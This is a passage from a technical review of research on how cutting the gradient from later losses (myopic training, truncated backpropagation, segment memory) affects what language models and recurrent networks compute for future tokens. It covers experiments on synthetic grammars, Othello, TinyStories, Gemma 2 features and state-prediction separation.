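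Longer texts could increase the gap, because each hidden state could then be useful at more later positions. The gap in GPT-2 rises along the sequence, which suggests this. But longer texts also give a model more positions from which to gather breadcrumbs, and more varied continuations make it harder to predict which information will be useful later. Experiments are needed to determine which effects are stronger.

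In the same online discussion, another commenter expected the effect of myopic training to grow considerably with scale, so that the computing power used for GPT-4 might produce only a GPT-3-level model. No experiment comes close to testing this, as the largest myopic language model trained from scratch in these studies is GPT-2 small. The later TinyStories models have about a hundredth as many weights in their layers.

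## The same gradient cut in recurrent networks and cached-memory transformers

Keeping the gradient from later losses takes more computing resources as sequences get longer, and several designs outside the myopia experiments drop some or all of it. They include small recurrent networks from around 1990 and transformers that process far more than 64 tokens.

### Elman's simple recurrent network

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, updating a single hidden state at each step. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) introduced one of the simplest designs. The network copies its hidden state into a set of "context units", then computes the next hidden state from that copy and the next input. Training adjusts the weights on the context units, but backpropagation treats the copied values as fixed inputs. It therefore doesn't carry the error at step 10 back to the computation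 at step 9 or any earlier step.

This amounts to myopic descent. The cut is in the same place as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, because later losses still train the weights that read the past. But the cut does more damage in Elman's network than in a transformer, where "apple" can attend to "grandma" directly. In Elman's network, information from step 2 reaches step 10 only if it survives in the hidden state through the seven steps in between, and those hidden states also have to produce the predictions at their own steps.

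The network can still remember some things that don't help immediately. Elman trained one on groups of three bits. The first two were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. Remembering the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the network needs both to predict the third. After training, its error dropped at every third bit. Elman also found that the network applied the same rule at every step, even where the next bit was random. Circuit sharing may therefore explain the memory, since the network takes in each bit with the same weights, whether or not that bit helps predict the next one.

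In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found traces of earlier letters in the hidden states of an untrained network, because each state feeds into the next. Training then almost eliminated these traces before the network learned to use context. They concluded that a network tends to lose information about earlier letters if that information doesn't help predict the next one.

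### Remembering the first letter of a string

*Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) tested this with strings that began with T or P and always ended with the same letter they began with. A small grammar generated the letters in between. English has similar dependencies. In "The dogs that chased the cat are playful", the verb "are" agrees with "dogs", five words earlier.

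In one version, the middle letters had the same probabilities whichever letter came first. After 2.4 million letters of training, the network still predicted T and P equally at the end. In another version, the first letter slightly changed the probabilities in the middle, and the network got 66.9 percent of the final letters right. Its accuracy was very high when the middle was short and fell to chance when the middle was seven letters long.

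The second result is the breadcrumbs pattern, in which each middle prediction slightly rewards keeping the first letter, which then helps the final prediction. The test strings came from the version with equal probabilities, so the network couldn't have worked out the first letter from the middle ones.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, repeated the comparison with a modified grammar that produced shorter strings. All four networks had 15 hidden units:

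| Study | Does the first letter affect the middle? | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | No | Both endings predicted equally | | |
| 1989 | Slightly | 66.9% | 11.3% | 21.8% |
| 1991 | No | 75% | 6.3% | 18.7% |
| 1991 | Yes, at some points | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 75 percent in the third row shows that the network sometimes kept the first letter even when the predictions in between didn't need it. The network had trained on 900,000 strings, or nearly 6 million letters, and did best when the middle was only three or four letters long. The first letter was much easier to keep when it was relevant at each step.

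The strings PSSSP and TSSST show why retaining the first letter is difficult. The network has to make the same predictions after P and after T until the last S, so backpropagation pushes the hidden states in the two strings toward each other. However, those states must stay different for the network to predict the final letter. With the gradient cut, the final loss can train the network to use any difference that remains at the last S, but not to preserve that difference at earlier letters.

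A network with 15 hidden units learned these two strings after about 10,000 passes. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues increased the number of letters in the middle from 2 to 12, training time grew exponentially. Larger networks learned faster, especially on the longer strings, because they had room for small differences that were useless at the time. These differences are neither pre-caching nor breadcrumbs, since no loss rewarded them at the positions where they survived.

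In some runs, the total error fell at first and then rose sharply, because learning the middle letters erased the information needed for the last one. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues noted that their procedure was therefore not guaranteed to perform gradient descent. Myopic descent with shared weights also lacks this guarantee, as described earlier.

A myopic transformer should have little trouble with these strings, because its last position could attend directly to the first letter. The recurrent network fails because it has to store the letter, while a transformer needs to prepare information in advance only if producing it takes some computation.

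### Restoring the gradient with backpropagation through time

Backpropagation through time treats each step of a recurrent network as another layer with the same weights, then sends the gradient back through all of them. Truncated backpropagation through time stops after a fixed number of steps, τ. In the earlier notation, it keeps the terms ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ with 0 ≤ j − i < τ. Setting τ to 1 leaves only the own-loss gradient, as in Elman's network. With τ = 5, the loss at step 10 trains the computation at steps 6 through 10.

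Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, compared the two methods on real text. They trained Elman-type networks on about 930,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text, and on the larger Switchboard collection. They also trained feedforward networks, which predict each word from several preceding words and keep no hidden state from one step to the next. The table gives test perplexities, with the best configuration of each kind chosen on separate data:

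| Network | Penn Treebank | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 141 | 85.1 |
| Recurrent, gradient cut | 137 | 81.3 |
| Recurrent, backpropagation through time | 123 | 77.5 |
| Cost of the cut (nats per word) | 0.108 | 0.048 |

The first gap is close to the 0.12 nats measured for GPT-2 small, but the models and texts are too different for the match to mean much. The smaller gap on Switchboard could come from having more training data or from the type of text. Mikolov and colleagues didn't test these separately.

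The GPT-2 experiment lacked a baseline like the feedforward network, which reads earlier words but not the results of any computation done on them. On the Penn Treebank, the fully trained recurrent network improves on the feedforward network by 0.137 nats, and the recurrent network trained with the gradient cut improves on it by 0.029, or 21 percent as much. On Switchboard, the network with the cut achieves 49 percent of the full improvement. Both percentages are far below the 94 percent of the improvement that myopic GPT-2 kept when the baseline was a model with no information about earlier words.

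These shares probably exaggerate what a transformer would lose. A recurrent network has to carry the earlier words in its hidden state, and the cut makes it worse at that too. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that when a network trained this way remembers useful information from several steps back, "it is more by luck than by design".

They also varied τ from 1 to 8, averaging over four networks with 250 to 400 hidden units, and found that four or five steps were enough. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from losses a few words away, but it doesn't show that preparing for more distant words is useless. The gradient passes through a sigmoid at every step, and the slope of a sigmoid is never more than a quarter. If each step halves the gradient, for example, only 3 percent remains after five steps. A longer τ would then add little, even if training on distant losses would be useful.

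### Stopping the gradient between segments

Attention connects distant positions in fewer steps than recurrence does, but a long text may not fit in memory during training. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits texts into segments. It saves every layer's hidden states from one segment so that positions in the next segment can attend to them. A stop-gradient on the saved states keeps gradients within the current segment.

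If X₁ and X₂ are the hidden states entering a layer for two consecutive segments, the keys available to the second segment are

K = [sg(X₁); X₂]W_K,

where the semicolon means that one set of rows goes above the other. The values use the same construction with W_V. As in the method of Wu and colleagues, the cut comes before the multiplication.

Unlike full myopic training, cutting the gradient only at segment boundaries preserves most of the gradient between nearby tokens. If a boundary is equally likely to fall at any position, two tokens d positions apart land in different segments with probability d/L, where L is the segment length and d ≤ L. With 128-token segments, a boundary cuts the gradient between adjacent tokens less than 1 percent of the time, and between tokens 64 positions apart half the time.

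The last position in a segment receives no future-loss gradient, but it may still compute information useful for later tokens because of circuit sharing. A model that learns to record the preceding word for use within a segment will probably also record it at the segment's last position.

Dai and colleagues tested a model with 128 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 26.77 with saved hidden states and 29.02 without them, a difference of 0.081 nats. Earlier hidden states are therefore useful to the next segment even though that segment's losses didn't train them. But both versions stop the gradient at the segment boundary, so the experiment doesn't measure how much stopping it raises perplexity.

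Some of the improvement also has little to do with long texts, because without saved states the first few tokens of each segment have almost no context. On One Billion Word, a dataset of shuffled sentences with no long-range connections, saved states still lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2, a drop in loss of 0.073 nats.

### Frozen and trainable memory

The Memorizing Transformer (2022) stores keys and values, rather than hidden states, and blocks the gradient into them. This is the stricter cut discussed earlier, applied only to the stored part of the text. In *Focused Transformer*, Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023) instead process the previous segment together with the current one and keep the gradient between them.

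They compared the two on PG-19, the collection of old books, giving both models access to the previous segment:

| Segment length | Trainable memory (perplexity) | Frozen memory (perplexity) | Cost of freezing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 14.18 | 14.68 | 0.035 |
| 1,024 | 14.17 | 14.46 | 0.020 |
| 2,048 | 14.11 | 14.43 | 0.022 |

This directly measures how much worse a model does when the gradient is cut at segment boundaries, and the difference is small. But these models read the previous segment in only one layer, so a restored gradient can reach that segment only through that layer. The frozen keys and values also come from slightly older weights, which may account for part of the difference. A model that reads earlier segments in every layer might be hurt more by the cut, or it might compensate because it has more ways to use the saved states.

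There is some evidence for the second possibility. Tworkowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same standard transformer in three ways and tested each version with 2,000 tokens of context. On GitHub code, perplexity was 6.72 for the Focused Transformer, 6.85 for Transformer-XL and 8.10 for the Memorizing Transformer. Of the three, only the Focused Transformer passes gradients across the boundary. Transformer-XL still came close, perhaps because it reads the previous segment in every layer, and on PG-19 it was slightly better, at 23.57 against 23.74. The Memorizing Transformer's poor result on code can't be attributed to the gradient alone, because it was also trained with a much longer memory.

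The gradient may help mainly by making distant information easier to find. When Tworkowski and colleagues let a standard transformer attend to earlier text from several documents, it spread its attention about evenly across them. Its training had not encouraged keys from different documents to differ. The Focused Transformer trains on a mixture of text from the same document and from unrelated ones, so later losses can adjust the earlier keys to make queries match the relevant ones more closely. Both parts of this method matter. Without the unrelated documents, performance got much worse as the memory grew.

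### How far the gradient has to reach

Models can use hidden states from much farther back than any gradient traveled in training. The Focused Transformer was fine-tuned with gradients over at most 2,000 tokens, but its perplexity on GitHub code kept falling as the context grew, from 6.72 at 2,000 tokens to 5.32 at 64,000. The Memorizing Transformer's perplexity also fell, from 8.10 to 7.26, with no gradient into its memory. A feature that helps a few hundred tokens later, such as a record of where a function was defined, can be just as useful much later in the file.

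The experiments on GPT-2 and TinyStories cut every gradient between positions within 64 tokens, and the segment experiments leave almost all of these gradients intact. With 2,048-token segments, two tokens 64 positions apart lose their gradient only about 3 percent of the time. The small harm from freezing memory is therefore compatible with greater harm from full myopic training, and with the finding that a few steps of backpropagation were enough for recurrent networks. Training on nearby losses may also produce most of a model's preparation for distant tokens, so cutting only the long-range gradient can't show how much the model prepares for them.

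## Which training signals produce features the next token does not need

A difference in loss shows how much a model gains from the future-loss gradient, but not which features depend on that gradient. Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers and traced individual features to the gradients that produced them. They found that a position can acquire a feature its own prediction does not need, either because later positions use it or because the same weights learned it for other positions.

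A feature here is a direction in the hidden state. Its strength at a position is the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector, such as the weights of a linear probe. A feature is next-token-useless if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. For example, the running sum on a receipt is next-token-useless at every price before "total". By this definition, two features that carry the same information are both useless, because an optimal predictor can drop either one and keep the other.

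### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

Choose one position i and one layer k, and consider the hidden state there. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let ℓⱼ[sg] be the same loss computed with a stop-gradient on the chosen hidden state. The two losses are equal, but their gradients differ by whatever passes back through that hidden state. Rofin and colleagues use this difference to split the gradient on the model's weights into three parts:

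direct = ∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓᵢ[sg]

pre-cached = Σ (∇ℓⱼ − ∇ℓⱼ[sg]), summed over all j other than i

shared = Σ ∇ℓⱼ[sg], summed over all j.

The direct part comes from the position's own loss and the pre-cached part from later losses, both through the chosen hidden state. The causal mask prevents earlier losses from contributing to the pre-cached part. The shared part is the gradient that bypasses the chosen hidden state. The three parts sum to the full gradient because the shared part equals Σ ∇ℓⱼ[sg] and the other two together equal the full gradient minus that sum.

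In the two-position model with a single weight, the full gradient at w = 1 was −2. This splits into two contributions from loss 2, −1 through the hidden state at position 2 and −1 through the hidden state at position 1.

| Chosen hidden state | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Position 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The gradient from loss 2 through position 1 is labeled pre-cached in the first row and shared in the second. The labels therefore describe how a gradient relates to one chosen hidden state.

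The choice of layer also matters. Suppose the chosen hidden state is the one at "grandma" after layer 3. If "makes" attended to "grandma" in layer 2, its loss also sends a gradient to the hidden state at "grandma" after layer 1. That gradient does not pass through the layer 3 state, so the formulas count it as shared, even though it is part of the future-loss gradient and can train the model to compute something at "grandma" for use at "makes". A large shared part can therefore include some pre-caching in lower layers.

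### Circuit sharing and how to remove it

A model that reads text with many parentheses has to detect whether one is open at the end of a phrase, because the next token may be the closing parenthesis. After "the" in "(see the map)", a noun will probably follow whether or not a parenthesis is open. But the weights that detect an open parenthesis at the ends of phrases also operate at "the", so the feature is likely to appear there too. This effect, called circuit sharing, can occur even if no later position reads the feature from "the".

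Rofin and colleagues remove only the transfer through shared weights between earlier and later parts of the sequence, using what they call *m*-untied training. The model has one set of weights for the positions before a chosen position m and a second set for those after it. Later positions still attend to the keys and values from earlier ones, and their losses still train the first set through attention. Positions within each part continue to share weights.

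Combining untied training with myopic training prevents the first set of weights from learning anything from the text after m, by either route. Rofin and colleagues compare the resulting model to a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres can't communicate.

### Circuits with two attention steps

Removing the future-loss gradient can do more than slow a model down. The circuit that copied "ball" after a second "the red" is called an induction head, and it needs two attention layers. The first records the preceding token at each position, and the second searches those records. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because, at the start, the position to be copied and the position searching for it share no information.

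In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied how this circuit develops. They generated sequences of characters in which the next character usually depended only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. A few trigger characters were each followed by a randomly chosen character that stayed the same throughout a sequence, so a model could predict it only from what had followed the trigger earlier. After the first occurrence, one-layer transformers predicted about 55 percent of these characters correctly. Two-layer transformers predicted over 99 percent correctly when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 percent when they varied.

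In a simplified version of the model, the circuit formed from the top down. The second layer first learned to copy whatever it attended to, while its attention was still spread almost evenly. It then learned which recorded predecessor to look for. Finally, the first layer learned to attend to the preceding character. Bietti and colleagues also proved that, in an idealized setting, three gradient steps in this order are enough to produce the circuit.

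The gradient for the last step reaches the first layer through the second layer's attention to earlier positions, so it is a future-loss gradient and myopic training would block it. A position's own loss provides little gradient to replace it, because the next character depends on the current one and knowing the preceding one as well doesn't help. On text like this, a myopic model could easily fail to develop an induction head however long it trained. In ordinary language, the preceding word does help predict the next one, so the first step can develop as a breadcrumb.

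Untied training does not have this effect because it keeps the gradient through attention, so the first set of weights can still learn to record information that is useful at later positions.

### Majority and Conditioned Majority

Rofin and colleagues tested these ideas on two invented tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. Each sequence had ten random tokens followed by ten that depended on them. In Majority, the second half repeated the most frequent token of the first half, with ties broken at random. In Conditioned Majority, it repeated the token that had most often followed "A".

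Majority needs only one attention step, which averages over the earlier tokens. Conditioned Majority needs two, like an induction head. Each position first has to record whether the token before it was "A", and a later position then counts the tokens recorded as following "A". The next token is random during the first half, so neither the most frequent token so far nor the preceding token helps predict it.

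Two-layer models trained in four ways, with ten random seeds each, gave these accuracies on the first token of the second half:

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Only the myopic models failed to learn Conditioned Majority. They reached 76 percent accuracy, but always guessing the same token would be right roughly half the time, because ties are common with so few tokens and a perfect score is possible only if any tied token counts as correct. The myopic models may have used a cruder rule, such as favoring tokens that were common overall.

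Rofin and colleagues conclude that the two-step circuit cannot develop without pre-caching. As with the sum of sines, this is slightly too strong for the tied model. At the last random token, the model has to predict the first answer, and if "A" came just before that token, the token itself is slightly more likely to be the answer. The loss at that position therefore weakly rewards recording the preceding token, and shared weights could spread that computation to every other position. This solution exists, although myopic training did not find it in 3,000 updates.

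During the random half, linear probes after the first layer tested for the two features that don't help predict the next token. They did worst on models that were both myopic and untied, and better when either the future-loss gradient or the shared weights were restored. Either one can therefore produce a feature that doesn't help the current prediction. The probes still detected some signal in models with both restrictions. This is unsurprising for Majority, because an untrained attention layer spreads its weight almost evenly, so its output already reflects how often each token has appeared.

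### Measuring the influence of each gradient

Removing a gradient changes the whole course of training, so Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed during an ordinary run. They first trained a model to the end and fitted probes to it. They then repeated the run with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. At each update, they compared the strength of a feature in the current model with its strength in the finished one. The mismatch R is half the square of the difference, and the influence of a gradient component G is

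influence = ∇R · G.

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that the component moves the feature toward its final value. Summing a component's influence over all updates gives its total contribution. For Adam, the method keeps a separate running average of each of the three components but scales them all by the same factor, so the parts still add up to the actual update.

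In the one-weight model, let the feature be the hidden state at position 1. It is 2 when w = 1 and 2.5 in the finished standard model, where w = 1.25. At w = 1, the mismatch is 0.125 and its gradient is −1. The direct gradient is 0 and the pre-cached and shared gradients are both −1, so their influences are 0, 1 and 1 respectively. Position 1's own loss therefore contributes nothing to the change in the feature, and the pre-cached and shared parts contribute equally.

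The measure is accurate only for small steps. With a step size of 0.1, these influences predict that the mismatch will fall by 0.2, more than the whole mismatch, but it actually falls by 0.12. A component's influence also doesn't measure what would happen without that component, because the other components might then produce the feature more slowly.

In Majority, the shared part contributed most to the feature during the random half. The direct part contributed most at the tenth token, where the next-token prediction depends on the feature. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached part produced the record of the preceding token in the untied model, but there was no clear pattern in the tied model. The untied model also did slightly better on the task and the probes. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the second half led the tied model to learn a less reliable shortcut.

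### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board and flipping the opposing pieces they enclose. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves, develops hidden states from which probes can read much of the board. Researchers have cited this as evidence that a next-token predictor can build a model of the world behind its data.

That model of the board is incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) suggest that networks trained on Othello moves recover only "enough of" the board to determine which moves are legal. They fine-tuned one such network to output the whole board. Even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the true one. They also fine-tuned five kinds of network on small sets of random labels for board positions. The networks were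 generally more likely to give two different boards the same label if both allowed the same moves.

Rofin and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients. They count an occupied square as useful if changing the color of its piece would change the set of legal next moves, and as useless otherwise. The same square can be useful on one turn and useless on the next. In a six-layer transformer, probes read the useful squares better than the useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the total influence of each part:

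| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the influences from later turns and shared weights are positive. The model therefore learns these squares through the other two signals, but less well because the direct signal is missing.

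The shared part seems to matter more than the pre-cached part. For useless squares, the midpoint of its interval is 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching. That makes sense in Othello, where a piece that doesn't affect the legal moves now may affect them on another turn, and the same weights track it on both turns. But some of the shared influence may come from later losses that reach lower layers of the same position, so the split is less certain than it looks in the table.

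The estimates come from one training run, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs, and they cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth turn. The interval for the direct influence on useless squares is wide, and its upper end is higher than the middle of the pre-cached interval, so the data don't establish that pre-caching contributes more to these squares than the direct signal does.

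Probes also recovered the board much less well from a myopic Othello model. That model predicted moves less accurately, so the poorer probe results could be due to it learning the game less well in general.

### Grammar and story position in TinyStories

Most of the features that Rofin and colleagues examined in small language models trained on children's stories did not need pre-caching. They tested the ten most common parts of speech, the ten most common grammatical relations (such as subject or object), and how far into the original story a token was. The models trained on 64-token excerpts from random places in the stories, so they had to infer a token's position in the story from the content.

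Probes for nearly all these features worked about equally well on standard and myopic models. In the standard models, the direct influence on parts of speech and grammatical relations was significantly larger than the pre-cached influence in all four layers. This fits the earlier breadcrumbs example, "My grandma makes".

The probe comparison is a fairly easy test for parts of speech, because many words nearly always have the same one. A probe can identify "the" as an article from the word alone, without using anything the model has computed. The influence measurements are better evidence because they track how the feature changes during training.

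For position in the story, the pre-cached influence was larger than the direct influence in the second and third layers, but smaller in the first and slightly smaller in the fourth. The pre-cached influence appeared partway through training, which may be when a circuit that uses this feature developed. Knowing how far the story has progressed could help predict many later words, even if it helps little with the next one.

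Rofin and colleagues suggest that pre-caching is needed for properties of a text more complex than syntax, but one such property is weak evidence for this. The 21 features also do not explain why the myopic models predicted these stories so much worse, since most of the features survived myopic training. The probes therefore mostly did not measure what those models lacked.

### Features in Gemma 2

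Retraining a large model twice to measure influence would take a lot of compute. Rofin and colleagues instead removed features from the trained Gemma 2 2B, a released Google model with about two billion parameters, and measured which predictions changed.

They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active directions out of a large set. This one had 16,384 features at layer 15, each with a short automatic description of the text that activates it. For each feature, they found passages where it was especially active, set it to zero at its most active token and compared the model's predictions over a window of ten tokens. They measured the change in each prediction as a KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The ratio Q is then

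Q = total change in the later predictions / change in the next prediction.

For example, if removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 nats and the later ones by 0.1 nats in total, Q is 0.5. They derive Q as an approximation to the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, assuming that the trained model already matches the true probabilities and that the effects are nearly linear.

After dropping features with little effect on any prediction, they had 14,565 left. Typical ratios were between about 0.1 and 1, but the extremes were very far apart:

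| Feature description (shortened) | Q |
|---|---|
| HTML or CSS code referencing scripts | 0.002 |
| French pronouns | 0.006 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Poverty and marginalized communities | 0.663 |
| Colons or punctuation marks | 757 |
| Software usage rights and licensing | 1,854 |
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,711 |

The low value for "An" makes sense because the word strongly restricts what can come next and matters much less afterward. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more common at both high and low values of Q. The logarithm of Q had a standard deviation of 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 5 in the first group and 3.4 in the second.

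When Rofin and colleagues strengthened high-Q features while the model generated text, it produced more code and punctuation than average. Strengthening low-Q features had no such effect. The researchers see the link with code as support for the idea that a model needs pre-caching to follow formal rules, such as keeping track of a program's structure.

There is a simpler explanation for the most extreme values of Q. In code, the next token is often almost certain, so removing a feature can hardly change the prediction. The denominator of Q is then close to zero, which makes Q very large even if the later effects are ordinary. If the later predictions change by 1 nat in total, a ratio of 13,711 means the next one changes by only 0.00007 nats. Q is also an average over passages, so a single passage with a nearly certain next token could dominate it. Comparing formal and ordinary features at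 tokens that are equally hard to predict would show how much of the link remains.

### High Q and look-ahead

Wu and colleagues proposed pre-caching as one possible reason hidden states contain look-ahead, which is information that can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one. If that were the main reason, the features with high Q should be the most useful for predicting those later tokens, but Rofin and colleagues found the opposite.

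They trained a linear map from Gemma's hidden state to a later token, up to five tokens ahead, and used the model's own final step to turn the map's output into probabilities. They measured how close each feature's direction was to the directions the map relied on most. This closeness correlated negatively with Q at every distance, meaning that the features that mattered most for the immediate prediction were also the ones the look-ahead map tended to use.

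Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it does support a modest version of the claim. As in the earlier "apple pie" example, a linear map can get look-ahead from features that mainly affect the next token. Much of the look-ahead that is easy to read from Gemma may come from such features.

The evidence is weaker on how the features arose, because Q shows which losses would push the finished model to restore a slightly weakened feature, not which losses built it. Suppose the loss at "grandma" trained the model to recognize a singular subject, and many later verbs came to depend on that feature. The feature could then have a high Q even though it began as a breadcrumb. Q also leaves out the shared part, which had the largest influence on useless squares in Othello.

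A feature can be useful at a later token without predicting that token. The running sum on a receipt is essential at "total", but three prices earlier it is almost no help in predicting the token three places later, because the prices in between are still unknown. The look-ahead map has to predict without those intermediate tokens, so it would barely detect pre-cached information that is useful only in combination with them. A high-Q feature of this kind would add to the negative correlation.

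The linear map is a further limitation, because it misses much of what the model itself can extract from a hidden state. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the token after next from a single hidden state of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. When the current token began a lowercase word, the better of two linear methods was right 26.4 percent of the time. Inserting the same hidden state into another run of the model, after a specially trained prompt, raised this to 51.9 percent. Some of that gain may come from computation in the remaining layers rather than from what the hidden state already contained.

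The map also stops five tokens ahead, so it can't detect preparation for anything further away. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that next-token training can produce hidden states with information about more distant tokens when a task demands it. The negative correlation is good evidence that pre-caching differs from short-range linear look-ahead, which is Rofin and colleagues' other conclusion. Because the two differ, the correlation doesn't show how much pre-caching Gemma does.

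## Whether predicting now and preparing for later compete

In a standard transformer, the hidden states that lead to the next-token prediction also supply the keys and values that later positions read. Monea and colleagues propose that these two jobs compete, so a model with a separate computation for each should predict better than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. They call this the state-prediction separation hypothesis, where "state" means what a position stores for later ones.

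Predicting the next token and storing information for later ones can share a hidden state without conflict. They compete only if the best vector for predicting differs from the best vector for storing and the model lacks room for both. A network with spare neurons, for example, could keep a running sum of the prices on a receipt without hurting its prediction of the next price. Monea and colleagues tested whether the two compete by changing the architecture. Unlike myopic training, their method blocks no gradients.

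### A separate slot for each prediction

Their design, State-Prediction Separation (SPS), adds a "predict" slot after every token. All these slots start from the same learned vector, and each has the same position encoding as the token before it. The start of the example sentence becomes

My, predict, grandma, predict, makes, predict.

The same layers and weights process both tokens and predict slots. The token "makes" attends to itself, to all earlier tokens and to the predict slots of the last 64 positions. The predict slot after "makes" attends to all of these and to itself. It starts with no information about the text, so it must get even the word "makes" through attention. Its final hidden state gives the probabilities for the next token, "the", and training computes a loss only at predict slots.

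The next 64 positions can read a predict slot's keys and values, after which the model discards them. The model keeps the tokens' own keys and values, so its long-term memory is the same size as a standard transformer's.

In this design, the loss on "the" reaches the hidden states at "makes" only through attention, as the losses on later tokens do. Training therefore shapes those hidden states only for use by the adjacent predict slot and later positions. The predict slot receives the gradient from its own loss directly, and it also receives gradients from future losses through positions that can still attend to it.

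The separation is incomplete because predict slots also store information for a while. *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, which retrained SPS independently, found that tokens mostly read information about the preceding token from its predict slot. Averaged over two training runs, the head that attended most to that slot gave it 0.80 of its attention, while the head that attended most to the token itself gave it 0.26. A token can also copy information from a predict slot and keep it after the slot is gone. If the two jobs do compete, this overlap would make the measured benefit of separating them too small.

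### Separation or extra computation

Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 20 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. SPS lowered the loss by 0.042 nats in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. Average accuracy on five benchmarks covering science questions, common sense and text completion rose by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

But SPS also runs every layer twice per token, and the second run could help by itself, much as filler tokens help some models. A control called Delayed State has the same predict slots and uses the same amount of computation. It keeps the predict slots' keys and values for the long term and discards the tokens' keys and values after 64 positions. The predict slot therefore has to do both jobs. The improvement from the standard model to Delayed State estimates the benefit of the extra step, and the further improvement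 to SPS estimates the benefit of separation:

| Parameters | Standard loss (nats) | Total gain from SPS | Gain from the extra step | Gain from separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53M | 3.107 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 131M | 2.858 | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 379M | 2.648 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| 831M | 2.537 | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| 1.68B | 2.458 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.020 |

The gain from separation stays between 0.019 and 0.021 nats at every size, while the gain from the extra step more than doubles, so in this comparison the growth with scale comes from the extra step. Separation accounts for half of the total gain in the smallest model and less than a third in the largest. Monea and colleagues call separation the key to the improvement and expect the total gain to keep growing beyond 1.68 billion parameters. They may be right about the architecture, but these losses are not evidence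 that the conflict between predicting now and preparing for later grows with scale.

The table's figures come from one training run per model. As a check, Monea and colleagues trained the 131M models on 10 billion tokens with three random seeds each. SPS beat the standard model by 0.050 nats and Delayed State by 0.015, and both differences were statistically significant. Judging from the test statistics, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.004 nats. The gain from separation is well above that noise, but the noise could hide a change in that gain of several thousandths of a nat between the smallest model and the largest.

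The benchmark results are less consistent with a constant gain from separation. SPS scored at most 0.4 points higher than Delayed State in the two smallest models, but 1.2 to 1.5 points higher in the three largest. These scores are noisy. For a similar average over eight benchmarks, *Which State Should Prediction Read?* found that the choice of test questions alone creates an uncertainty of about half a point either way.

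All the models trained on one corpus, as did those in the independent rerun, which found a total gain of 0.044 nats at the 131M size. Monea and colleagues also tested their models on four other text collections. SPS beat Delayed State on these by 0.048 to 0.095 nats, with much of the difference coming from books. On the other three collections, its average advantage was 0.035 to 0.046 nats in the four larger models, with no clear trend. Separation may therefore help more on text unlike the training data.

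### What the controls leave open

Delayed State has a handicap unrelated to competition between the two jobs. All predict slots enter the first layer with the same vector, so their keys and values in that layer contain no information about the words. Once the tokens' own keys and values are gone, the first layer has no access to those words. This may account for some of the 0.02 nats. But it affects one layer in eight in the smallest model and only one in 48 in the largest, so if it were the main cause, the advantage of SPS should have shrunk with size.

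A second control, 2x Memory, keeps the keys and values of both tokens and predict slots. It needs 75 to 81 percent more memory when generating text, yet SPS's loss was lower by 0.008 nats in the smallest model and by 0.019 to 0.025 nats in the others, so more memory can't explain the gain from SPS. Monea and colleagues attribute the difference to the predict slots again having to store information for the long term. Another possible cause is that attention has twice as many entries to search, which may make the relevant ones harder to find, as with the padded multiplication problems.

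In a third variant, Reverse SPS, the model predicts at the token and uses the predict slot only for long-term storage. Its attention pattern is the same as Delayed State's, and the two differ only in where training computes the loss. Reverse SPS separates prediction from storage without adding an extra step before the prediction. The main comparison across five sizes doesn't include it, so it doesn't help show how much of the gains in the table come from the separation and how much from the extra step.

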